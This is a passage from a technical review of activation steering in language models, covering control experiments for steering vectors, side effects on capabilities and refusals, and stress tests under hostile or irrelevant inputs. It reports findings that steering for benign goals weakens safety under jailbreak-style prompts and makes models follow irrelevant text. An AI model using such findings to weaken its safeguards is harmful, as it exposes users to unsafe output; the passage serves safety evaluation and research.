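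The vector's direction did matter, because reversing the real vector changed the effect from +4.23 to −3.90, which a general disturbance would not explain. But the fully random vectors also raised the score, by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. If the steered model had been compared only with the unsteered one, all 4.23 would have appeared to come from the concept.

### Why flipped labels keep the direction

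A quarter of the label-flipped vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. The four that outperformed it all had similarities above 0.80, so their success is weak evidence of what unrelated vectors can do.

The toy example from the introduction to CAA shows how this happens. Its two activation differences were (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), which average to (2, 0, 0). Flipping the labels of both pairs reverses this vector to (−2, 0, 0), while flipping only one pair gives (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, −1), at right angles to it. Counting the case where neither pair is flipped, two of the four possible labelings keep the vector on its original line.

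Using more pairs shortens the flipped vector, but the part along the real vector typically remains as large a share of its length. The positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and so does everything else in the differences. With n pairs, both the part along the real vector and the total length of the average shrink in proportion to 1/√n. This leaves the flipped vector much shorter than the real one, but the researchers then increase its strength until its KL divergence matches, which makes up for the lost length.

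The typical size of the cosine between a flipped vector and the real one is therefore about

A = (typical size of a pair's difference along the real vector) / (typical length of a pair's difference)

where both typical values are root mean squares. In the toy example A is 2/√5, or 0.89. For the Qwen vector it was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58. Adding more pairs does not by itself reduce it. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from the Qwen family, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it well.

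This is a problem for CAA because Braun found that steering works best when the pair differences agree in direction. That agreement also makes A large, so label-flipped controls resemble the real vector most for the behaviours that steer best.

The researchers pooled all 960 controls and found that vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect, and those near 0.5 produced 85%. They did this analysis after the preregistered tests, and it covers one behaviour and one layer of one model. It suggests that many vectors can produce much of the same effect, so beating random vectors doesn't show that the real vector is the only one, or the best one, for the behaviour.

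The p-value for label flipping also depends on the assumption that, if the concept played no part, either member of a pair would have been equally likely to carry the positive label. In this dataset, every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes". The vector could therefore include a general preference for "No", and the experiment could not test for this.

### Positive controls and new data

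Failing a test reveals little if no vector can pass it, so the researchers tried the same approach on two other behaviours, continuing English text in French and reducing toxicity, in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They used 512 test items and 999 controls of each kind. The French vectors passed every test in both models, including the one for the worst items. The toxicity vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The tests can therefore detect a sufficiently specific effect.

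These three passes are fragile, since none survived when the researchers recalculated them with a sensitivity parameter, Γ, of 1.10. In the usual definition, this allows the odds of a label pointing one way to be 1.1 to 1 instead of even, a probability of about 52% instead of 50%. Unlike in the sycophancy experiment, the researchers flipped the labels of exactly half of the pairs in each block of 16. This cancels anything that all the pairs share equally, so these controls probably resembled the real vectors less than the sycophancy controls did.

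The sycophancy result did not carry over well to new data. The researchers built new vectors from a set of fact-checking claims and tested them on 1,024 other claims. Qwen's logit difference rose by 0.37, but DeepSeek's did not reliably improve and Gemma 3 27B's moved in the wrong direction. Steering did not reliably increase the share of correct choices in any of the three models, and none passed the full set of tests. The separate study with human raters described earlier also gave mixed results.

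### An average of zero can hide a wide spread

Raj's control experiment seems to give a much more favourable result. It covered 109 steering settings across seven behaviours and the four models from Raj's tests on written answers. On held-out questions, CAA moved the probability of the matching answer in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. As controls for each setting, Raj tested 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 label-flipped vectors of equal length and 20 random vectors matched on KL divergence. The last column of the table gives the share of settings in which CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

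| Controls | Average gain | CAA above the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96.3% |
| Random, equal KL divergence | 0.003 | 84.4% |
| Label-flipped, equal length | 0.001 | 72.5% |

All three averages are close to zero, and Raj concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction. This is compatible with the narrower result in *SteerCheck*, because the two studies made different comparisons. A label-flipped vector is as likely to point away from the real vector as towards it, so the effects of several such vectors can cancel out when averaged. If four of them change a score by 4, 2, −2 and −4, their average effect is zero. A real vector with an effect of 4.2 is then well above the average but only 0.2 above the highest of the four.

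Raj's averages would also hide a general drift in one direction, because Raj counted a fall in the behaviour as a gain when subtracting a vector. If any push of a certain size raised the probability of sycophantic answers by 0.05, it would count as +0.05 in the settings meant to increase sycophancy and −0.05 in those meant to reduce it, and the two would largely cancel in the average. *SteerCheck* measured change in one fixed direction, which is partly why its random vectors had an average effect well above zero.

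The last column is therefore more informative than the averages. Against label-flipped vectors, the share was 95.7% for Llama 2 but only 53.1% for Llama 3.1. With only 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two highest control values, so the share is a rough guide and not a significance test. Still, a vector no different from its controls would exceed that level only about 5% to 10% of the time. Raj's experiment is good evidence that CAA usually does more than steering in a random direction across a range of behaviours, but weaker evidence that the effect in any particular setting comes from the intended concept.

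### What a successful control leaves open

A vector can outperform every random control and still fail to represent the intended concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built CAA vectors from questions on whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. In the training questions, A, B and C always stood for those labels in that order. The researchers then reassigned the letters in the test questions without changing the vectors. If a vector represented "expected", it should have favoured whichever letter now stood for that label.

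With the original letters, steering increased the model's preference for the target answer by 4.63, measured in log-likelihood after subtracting the average effect of random vectors of equal length. When the letters were assigned to the answers in five other ways, the preference for the original letter rose by 3.00 to 4.13. The change in preference for the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 and was negative in two of the five. The vectors mostly encoded letters rather than meanings, which the comparison with random vectors did not reveal. On a dataset of moral judgements, however, the effect of steering followed the meaning under all five new assignments.

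Even a direction that causes a behaviour may not be the model's own representation of it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if some direction has no effect on the later layers, adding any amount of it to a steering vector leaves the output the same. If the third number in the toy example had no effect on those layers, (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) would steer identically, and no test of behaviour could show which one the model itself uses. The mathematical argument holds for small steps, but the experiments are less convincing. In one, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects on Llama 3.1 8B, but this could also happen if neither vector had much effect.

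### When the cause matters

Steering can produce a useful result without a meaningful direction. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) trained a small component that sets the steering strength separately for each token and layer. They tested it on 11 tasks, including refusing unsafe requests and reasoning step by step. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

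| Direction | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples of the concept | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Random | 32.0% | 72.4% |

A random direction with a learned strength did better than the meaningful direction with a fixed strength. Across the four models tested, random directions were competitive on six of the 11 tasks, including refusal. Training had evidently produced the right behaviour by controlling when and how strongly the direction was applied.

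A user who wants fewer unsafe answers may reasonably not care why steering works, and a developer can support the claim that it reduces them by testing for that directly. Knowing why it works matters when the claim extends to situations the tests did not cover. For example, a vector that only makes the model say "No" more often could pass a sycophancy test in which users are always wrong, then fail when users are right.

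The cause also matters to a developer who wants to use the same vector to detect a concept. In Hsu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, the meaningful directions averaged 96% accuracy across layers at identifying the concept, compared with 66% for random ones. The random directions could steer the model fairly well, but reading the activations along them would be a poor way to monitor the model for the concept.

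## Side effects on capabilities and on other safety behaviour

A control experiment helps explain why a vector works, but it doesn't show what else the vector changes. A developer who steers a model against hallucination needs to know whether the model can still do arithmetic and still refuses dangerous requests. Studies of steering often test capabilities with an exam such as MMLU but don't test refusals.

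### Steering within a budget

Raj treated lost ability as a cost and asked how strongly a developer can steer without exceeding a fixed budget. The procedure, which Raj applied to CAA, has five steps:

1. **Choose the layer by its effect on behaviour alone.** Raj tried every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then tried eight strengths between −2 and 2 on the nine layers around the best one. The layer with the largest combined effect in both directions won.
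2. **Set a budget.** Accuracy could fall by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene).
3. **Pick the strongest permitted setting.** For each strength, Raj calculated a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength was permitted only if the lower end of this interval stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks. Raj took the permitted strength with the largest effect on behaviour, or zero if no other strength qualified.
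4. **Freeze the setting.** No later result could change it.
5. **Retest on held-out data.** A setting survived if its effect on behaviour was reliably above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget by the same cautious measure.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 combinations for each budget.

| Budget | Combinations with a permitted strength above or below zero | Survived the retest | Survivors as a share of all 56 |
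|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 77% |

The effect on behaviour carried over almost perfectly to the held-out questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945, as mentioned above. The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the held-out ones. Most failures were on the benchmarks. With a 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour as intended, but only nine kept all three benchmarks within the budget.

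Some of those failures are probably due to chance. Suppose that, on 1,500 MMLU questions, steering makes 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right. The margin of error for a paired comparison is about 1.4 points, so the setting fails a 1-point budget even though the score doesn't change. Raj acknowledges this problem. The search also favours settings whose losses happened to look small on the first set of questions, so their losses tend to be larger on the second. A failure against a 1-point budget therefore means little without larger tests than these.

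A more serious problem appeared when Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two tasks that the budget did not cover. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose by an average of 6.6%. An increase of this size would raise a perplexity of 20, equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, to about 21.3. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, more than three times the budget.

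Only 14 of the 56 GSM8K results showed a reliable loss on their own. The other 42 don't show that mathematics was unharmed, because Raj used just 64 problems. If steering made 11 correct answers wrong and four wrong answers right, accuracy would fall by 10.9 points with a margin of error of 11.6, and the result would count as inconclusive. The average across the 56 results is better supported than most of the individual results, and the losses tended to grow with the strength of the steering, as real damage would. But Raj tested every setting on the same 64 problems, so the average is less precise than it would be with 56 independent tests.

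GSM8K's longer answers are a likely reason its scores fell while those on the protected benchmarks held up. MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag only compare fixed answers. GSM8K requires the model to write out its working, with the vector added at every token, so a small disturbance early on can spoil the rest. If so, a budget based on multiple-choice exams will tend to underestimate the damage to tasks that require extended reasoning.

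### Strength and lost accuracy

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of a commercial model, found a range of steering strengths that did little damage. Anthropic steered its own Claude 3 Sonnet, now several generations old, with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics. At strengths between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU and on a set of medical research questions stayed close to normal for all 29 features. Outside this "sweet spot", accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The range applies only to that model and the study's way of scaling the features. Anthropic also estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which added enough noise to hide a small loss.

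*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses when the model had to reason in writing before choosing an answer. The study tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that picks sparse-autoencoder features and their strengths based on a user's description of the desired behaviour. The researchers used it to steer Llama models towards 14 behaviours, such as being humorous, authoritative or misleading, while the models answered 171 MMLU questions. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how well it showed the behaviour and from 1 to 5 for coherence.

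| Model | Measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

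The loss depended heavily on the behaviour. On the smaller model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards educational and accessible ones cut it to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark its final choice in the required format, so part of the loss reflects broken answers rather than lost knowledge, though a broken answer is no more helpful to a user than a wrong one.

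Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompt hardly changed the behaviour. It raised the score by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one, and a method with so little effect will rarely do damage. They also tested Auto Steer only at the strengths it chose for itself, so we don't know whether a gentler setting would have kept most of the effect with smaller side effects. SteerScope, which compares methods at many strengths, better supports the same conclusion. In that comparison, steering methods that expressed a concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects.

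Coherence and accuracy were related, but not closely enough for one to replace the other. Answers with the lowest coherence scores were right 30–35% of the time, and those with the highest were right 70–90% of the time. However, the correlation for individual answers was about 0.30, so coherence accounted for about 9% of the variation in accuracy.

### Changes in other safety behaviour

Anthropic's study also found early evidence of side effects on other safety behaviour. Raising the strength of a feature that responded to discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, even though the feature did not particularly respond to text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. These changes occurred within the range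 of steering strengths that left MMLU scores largely intact.

Some side effects were welcome. Steering with either of two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories that Anthropic measured. The multiple-perspectives feature reduced the age bias score by 17%, while accuracy on the bias test held steady. But the study covered only 29 features out of millions and relied on multiple-choice questions.

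*SteeringSafety* (ICML 2026) measured such effects much more broadly. Its 18 datasets cover nine areas: refusal of harmful requests, implicit bias, explicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy ("epistemic integrity"), and moral and political judgement. The researchers applied five steering methods, including CAA, to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered towards one goal at a time and tested the model on everything else.

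*SteeringSafety* summarises the results with two formulas. Write y for a model's score on a dataset before steering and y′ for its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. Then

effectiveness = mean of (y′ − y) / (1 − y), over the datasets in the target area

entanglement = √(mean of (y′ − y)²), over the datasets in all other areas

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes elsewhere.

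Suppose steering against hallucination raises the share of answers without hallucinations from 0.60 to 0.70. Effectiveness is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. On four other datasets, the scores change by 0.06, −0.08, 0 and 0. The mean of the squares is 0.0025, and entanglement is its square root, 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A single fall of 0.10 with no change on the other three would also give 0.05, so several small changes and one large one can produce the same entanglement. Because the formula squares each change, it also counts improvements and losses alike.

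The researchers therefore also separated harmful changes from beneficial ones, leaving out political views, where neither direction counts as better. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. Harmful changes were also larger, and made up 84.3% of the total squared change. The next table shows the side effects of steering against hallucination and bias, averaged over the methods and models. "Harmful" is the share of squared change that made the model worse.

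| Area tested | Hallucination steering: entanglement | Harmful | Bias steering: entanglement | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.8 points | 70% | 0.7 points | 87% |
| Bias | 2.9 | 83% | – | – |
| Hallucination | – | – | 2.2 | 52% |
| Social behaviour | 4.2 | 62% | 3.7 | 67% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% | 0.8 | 85% |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 3.1 | 61% | 3.1 | 76% |
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 90% | 3.4 | 93% |

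These averages are modest, partly because they include settings that barely changed the model. Steering against bias never achieved more than 20% of the possible improvement. Steering to stop models from inventing facts had essentially no effect on Gemma or Qwen. Two of the methods raised Llama's accuracy by about half, but it started so low that even with the best settings Llama answered only about 11% of the validation questions correctly.

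Steering models to stay faithful to a supplied text was more effective in some cases, but it also had the most erratic side effects. In the political test, models choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement. When steered for faithfulness, Gemma moved to the left of its starting point and Llama moved to the right. Across the models, hallucination steering shifted political views by between 28% to the left and 25% to the right. A developer could not have used the shift found in one model to correct for side effects in another in advance.

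The political test's scores are based on the relative probabilities of the two options, because the models' written replies often named neither. In the standard tests, this happened in 67% of Llama's replies and 35% of Gemma's. The shifts are therefore changes in a forced choice and may not show up in the opinions the models express in conversation.

Steering towards one good quality also made others worse. On Qwen, reducing implicit bias (stereotyped guesses about people) could increase explicit bias (agreement with toxic statements). In another experiment, the researchers steered models towards the morally correct answer to short dilemmas. Llama improved by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods also increased both kinds of bias and made Llama invent more facts. The researchers suggest that models may represent many concepts in overlapping directions, so that changing one changes the others,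 but their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

Steering seems to have little effect on reasoning in the benchmark, but the models had to answer those questions with a single token. Raj and Sprejer and colleagues found the larger losses on tasks that needed written working. The benchmark's results for social behaviour, such as sycophancy and posing as human, come from about 110 prompts per behaviour and a model judge that agreed only moderately well with people, so the researchers treat them as trends rather than exact measurements.

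### Stable exam scores, changed refusals

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, November 2026) showed how much a model's refusals can change while its exam scores stay the same. The paper used persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. In "preventative" steering, a developer adds such a vector while fine-tuning the model on data that would teach it the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to write it into the weights. The developer removes the vector before using the model. Because this is a training technique, the results don't directly measure the side effects of inference-time steering, but they do test whether a capability check can reveal a change in safety.

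Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Within each series, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points, and the answers stayed equally coherent or became slightly more coherent. The table shows how often the models carried out harmful requests from the HarmBench and XSTest benchmarks at strengths of 0 and 3.

| Model | HarmBench, hallucination vector | HarmBench, sycophancy vector | XSTest, sycophancy vector |
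|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

With the hallucination vector, harmful compliance on HarmBench fell by 39 to 85 points, but hallucination, which the vector was meant to prevent, stayed at 70% or more on every model. The beneficial side effect was therefore much larger than the intended effect. The vector may mostly have prevented damage from the training data, because fine-tuning on the hallucination examples without steering left Llama complying with 61% of harmful requests, compared with 8% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy examples.

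With the sycophancy vector, the two benchmarks disagreed on all three models. On the largest, compliance rose by 17 points on XSTest, but a developer who ran only HarmBench would have seen no change. Each figure comes from a single training run without a margin of error, so the small differences, such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9%, could be chance. The falls with the hallucination vector are large and consistent, so chance is unlikely to explain them. It is unclear how far these falls reflect better judgement, because the safety tests covered only harmful requests, and a model that had become more reluctant in general would also score better on them.

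The audit shows why MMLU, or any single capability score, cannot certify that steering is neutral for safety. MMLU contains no requests that a model should refuse, so a vector that made a model comply with every harmful request but left its exam answers unchanged would not change the score. Adding more capability tests would not solve this, because they don't contain such requests either. Conversely, a model can refuse everything it should and still have lost capabilities such as long division.

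The average score on a safety benchmark can stay the same after steering even if the model's behaviour has changed, because new refusals and new failures to refuse can cancel out. Comparing the answers to each prompt before and after steering would reveal these changes.

### Ways to limit the damage

Limiting how far steering may move the model's predictions can reduce side effects. In its standard tests, *SteeringSafety* discarded any combination of layer and strength whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions was above 0.1. Without this limit, steering against hallucination was more effective, but side effects, measured as entanglement, often more than doubled. For Llama, one method's validation score for staying faithful to a supplied text was 0.49 with the limit and 0.66 without it.

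Entesari and colleagues built the limit into the search for the vector. Their method, MISVO, adjusts the activations just before the model converts them into token probabilities. It searches for changes that raise a given reward score after subtracting a penalty based on the approximation to KL divergence given in the previous section. In six of seven combinations of model and task, MISVO achieved a higher average reward than the other methods tested. Its answers were comparable in diversity and coherence to those from Best-of-N, which samples several answers from the unmodified model and keeps the best. The experiments covered human preferences and programming, so they don't show whether the penalty protects other safety behaviour.

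A limit on average KL divergence can also miss rare but serious changes. Suppose the divergence is 0.02 on 99% of prompts and 5 on the remaining 1%. The average is about 0.07, within the limit of 0.1, even though the model behaves very differently on one prompt in a hundred. If the check uses no harmful requests, as in *SteeringSafety*'s filter, the average does not directly measure how the model's responses to them change.

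Conditional steering is meant to avoid side effects by applying the vector only where it is needed. The version in *SteeringSafety* compares a prompt's activations with a reference direction and steers only if the similarity is on the required side of a threshold. For hallucination, this was usually the most effective of the three settings and added little entanglement. It did worse for bias because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary ones, so it often steered when it should not have.

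When calibrated to pick out harmful requests, the gate had an F1 score of at least 0.88 for every method and model. For questions that tempt a model to invent facts, its score was only 0.70 to 0.78 on Gemma. Even with a gate, steering Llama to be more faithful to supplied texts made it more willing to carry out harmful requests, far more explicitly biased and worse at moral questions.

A third approach is to remove the harmful part of the steering vector. Luo and colleagues do this for a type of steering that acts on the queries inside attention heads and draws attention away from important tokens. A head compares its query with a "key" for each earlier token and draws most information from the tokens that match best, so changing the query can make the model miss facts in the prompt. In one example, a mathematics problem stated the price of a pizza, but the steered model replied that the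 price was missing.

Luo and colleagues first measured how the keys of the important tokens differ from those of the rest. They then removed the parts of the steering vector that lie along the main directions of difference, leaving a vector orthogonal (at right angles) to them. They did this only in the 20% of heads where the vector was most likely to divert attention. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. A model judge rated corrigibility from 1 to 4, and the TruthfulQA score combines truth and informativeness.

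| Method | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1 | 75.2% | 66.3% |
| CAA | 2.79 | 76.8 | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| Conditional steering | 2.28 | 58.2 | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 22.5% | 34.2% |
| Query steering, harmful part removed | 3.19 | 65.9 | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Removing the harmful part reduced the drop in GSM8K score from 52.7 points to 8.6 and hardly weakened the steering. Conditional steering did less damage than CAA but changed both target behaviours much less.

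The unprotected methods probably look worse here than they would with carefully chosen settings. Luo and colleagues applied the vectors at every layer and chose the strength with the greatest effect on the target, regardless of side effects. With Raj's CAA settings, which were limited to one layer and a 3-point budget, the GSM8K score fell by about 10 points, compared with 61 in Luo and colleagues' results. Weaker steering at one layer may therefore provide much of the benefit of an elaborate method, though with a smaller effect on the target.

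The projection also needs examples of the abilities to protect. Luo and colleagues found that examples from a single field worked about as well as a mixture, which suggests that the method preserves something general about how the model processes a prompt. They did not test whether the method also preserves refusal, fairness or political neutrality. It does not transfer directly to CAA, because adding a vector to the residual stream changes not only the queries but also the keys and everything that later layers compute.

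## Tests under changed and hostile inputs

A developer chooses the steering layer and strength using the prompts available during testing, but users will send different ones. They may write in another language, attach an irrelevant document or try to get around the model's safety training. The developer can't choose new settings for each message, so a useful stress test keeps the settings fixed and changes only the input.

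Suppose a developer steers a model to refuse fewer harmless requests. At a strength of 1, steering cuts needless refusals by 4 percentage points and lowers the safety score under hostile prompts by 2 points. At a strength of 3, it cuts needless refusals by 12 points and lowers the safety score by 30 points. Reporting the best result from each test would show a 12-point gain and a 2-point loss, although no single strength produces both.

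Steering can also weaken without an attack. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests 36 vectors, built from prompts designed to bring out a particular style, on models summarising texts and writing emails. The traits showed up much less in these tasks. Weaker control over style is a nuisance, but a safeguard that weakens in the same way can allow harm.

### Fewer refusals, weaker safeguards

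Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer more of these requests and checked whether anything else changed. They call this property specificity and divide it into three kinds:

- **General specificity** means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, which they tested with MMLU and GSM8K.
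- **Control specificity** means that it preserves closely related behaviour, in this case refusing requests that really are harmful.
- **Robust specificity** means that it still preserves this related behaviour when the inputs change, in this case under hostile prompts.

For each kind of input, they subtracted the unsteered model's score from the steered model's score on the same inputs. Hostile prompts also make the unsteered model less safe, and the subtraction keeps that loss from counting against steering.

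They tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three have come up before: the mean difference, a linear classifier's direction and ReFT-r1. The fourth trains a vector directly to make the desired answers more likely. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for needless refusal, takes out some of its overlap with the direction for justified refusal, and removes the resulting direction from the activations.

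Goyal and Daumé included harmful requests paired with refusals in their training examples so that the vectors would preserve justified refusals. They chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap on validation data between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. Each test used 500 queries, except the hostile one, which paired each of 25 hostile prompts with each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the safety of the answers.

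The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first row gives the unsteered scores and the others give the changes from them.

| Method | Harmless requests answered | Harmless requests answered, new benchmark | Safety, ordinary harmful requests | Safety, hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Mean difference | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear classifier | +0.10 | +0.32 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
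| Trained vector | +0.04 | −0.21 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

On ordinary harmful requests, safety hardly changed except with the linear classifier. Under hostile prompts, the safety score fell by 0.19 to 0.30, from a baseline of only 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. The paper describes this as a drop of 35–55%, which is relative to the baseline.

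Safety under hostile prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. The falls were largest on Llama 3.1 8B. They ranged from 0.05 to 0.18 on Qwen2.5 7B, 0.08 to 0.15 on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.10 to 0.16 on Gemma 2 2B. These smaller falls are less certain than they would be with 2,500 independent answers, because the answers share 25 hostile prompts. If answers under the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the full set would give only as much information as about 230 independent answers. The falls on Llama 3.1 8B are too large for this to matter much.

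General abilities mostly survived, so neither a capability check nor an ordinary safety check would have revealed the problem. Including harmful requests in the training examples did little to prevent it. Without them, the four methods that add a vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety under hostile prompts by 0.27 to 0.32. Including them seems to have helped the directly trained vector, since the drop in safety shrank from 0.32 to 0.19, but that vector also stopped working as intended. On the new benchmark, it lowered the share of harmless requests answered by 0.21, whereas the version trained without harmful requests had raised that share by 0.32.

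Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation by plotting the model's activations along their two directions of greatest variation. Harmful requests inside hostile prompts lay close to harmless requests, so a vector that moves the model towards answering harmless requests would also move it towards answering the disguised harmful ones. This explanation is plausible, but a two-dimensional plot omits most of the activation space, and they did not test it by intervening on the overlap.

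Two other 2026 studies, *Steering Externalities* and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, also found that steering for benign purposes can weaken a model's safeguards.

### Following the wrong text

Goyal and Daumé ran a parallel experiment on hallucination. They wanted models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training, as a model should when a user gives it newer information. In the control test, they asked questions without any text to see whether the model could still answer from memory. In the robustness test, they supplied text on the same topic that didn't answer the question. For example, one question was who won the American college basketball championship in 1994, and the text gave the winner for 1996.

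The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one. The ranges cover the five steering methods.

| Model | Text contradicts memory | No text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 → 0.52–0.57 | 0.49 → 0.43–0.52 | 0.46 → 0.21–0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 → 0.76–0.82 | 0.42 → 0.39–0.47 | 0.25 → 0.01–0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 → 0.60–0.67 | 0.32 → 0.25–0.32 | 0.22 → 0.04–0.08 |
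| Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 → 0.63–0.69 | 0.18 → 0.14–0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01–0.04 |

Steering worked on the task it was built for and largely preserved the models' ability to answer from memory. But when given irrelevant text, three of the four models almost stopped giving the right answer. The training examples included contradictory texts to follow and questions without any text, but no irrelevant texts to ignore, so the vectors may have captured a tendency to use the supplied text whether or not it is relevant. The score counts only matches with the right answer, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong answers came from the irrelevant text.

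Irrelevant text is common in real use. A system that searches documents before answering will often retrieve text that is on topic but doesn't contain the answer. A developer could therefore encounter this failure even when nobody is attacking the system.

Most earlier work would have missed both failures. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 papers that introduced or compared steering methods, including those on Inference-Time Intervention, CAA and AxBench. Eight tested fluency or general performance, and two tested related behaviour at least in part. None tested whether related behaviour held up when the inputs changed. Some tested whether the intended effect carried over to new data, as Li and colleagues did with their truthfulness directions, but a vector that keeps its intended effect on new inputs can still weaken a safeguard on them.

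### Three gates at one strength

*FaithSteer-BENCH* makes the fixed setting a rule. Ding, Hu and colleagues fix the layer and the vector, choose one strength on separate calibration questions, and keep it for every later test. The steered model then faces three gates:

1. **Control.** On unaltered questions, the average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the effect must not vary too much between questions.
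2. **Ability.** Average accuracy on four general benchmarks may fall by at most 0.02.
3. **Robustness.** The model must keep at least 80% of its score under the worst of six stresses.

The third gate uses a ratio called retention:

retention = steered score under stress / steered score on unaltered questions

Two of the stress tests add instructions, one assigning the model a role and one imposing a standpoint. The others relabel the options, translate the questions into Chinese, encode their text, or build the vector from a tenth of the usual data.

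The benchmark covers eight behaviours, but only the refusal questions were tested under all six stresses, and only with two methods, CAA and one the paper labels ITI. The paper's ITI adds a classifier's direction to the residual stream, whereas the original Inference-Time Intervention shifts selected attention heads. Testing both methods on four models gives eight method-model pairs. The last column of the table shows the results recalculated without the encoded questions.

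| Model | Method | Target probability, unsteered → steered | Change in ability | Worst retention | Worst retention without encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | CAA | 0.65 → 0.77 | +0.015 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ITI | 0.65 → 0.77 | −0.113 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | CAA | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.005 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | ITI | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.060 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
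| Qwen2.5 7B | CAA | 0.62 → 0.66 | −0.018 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
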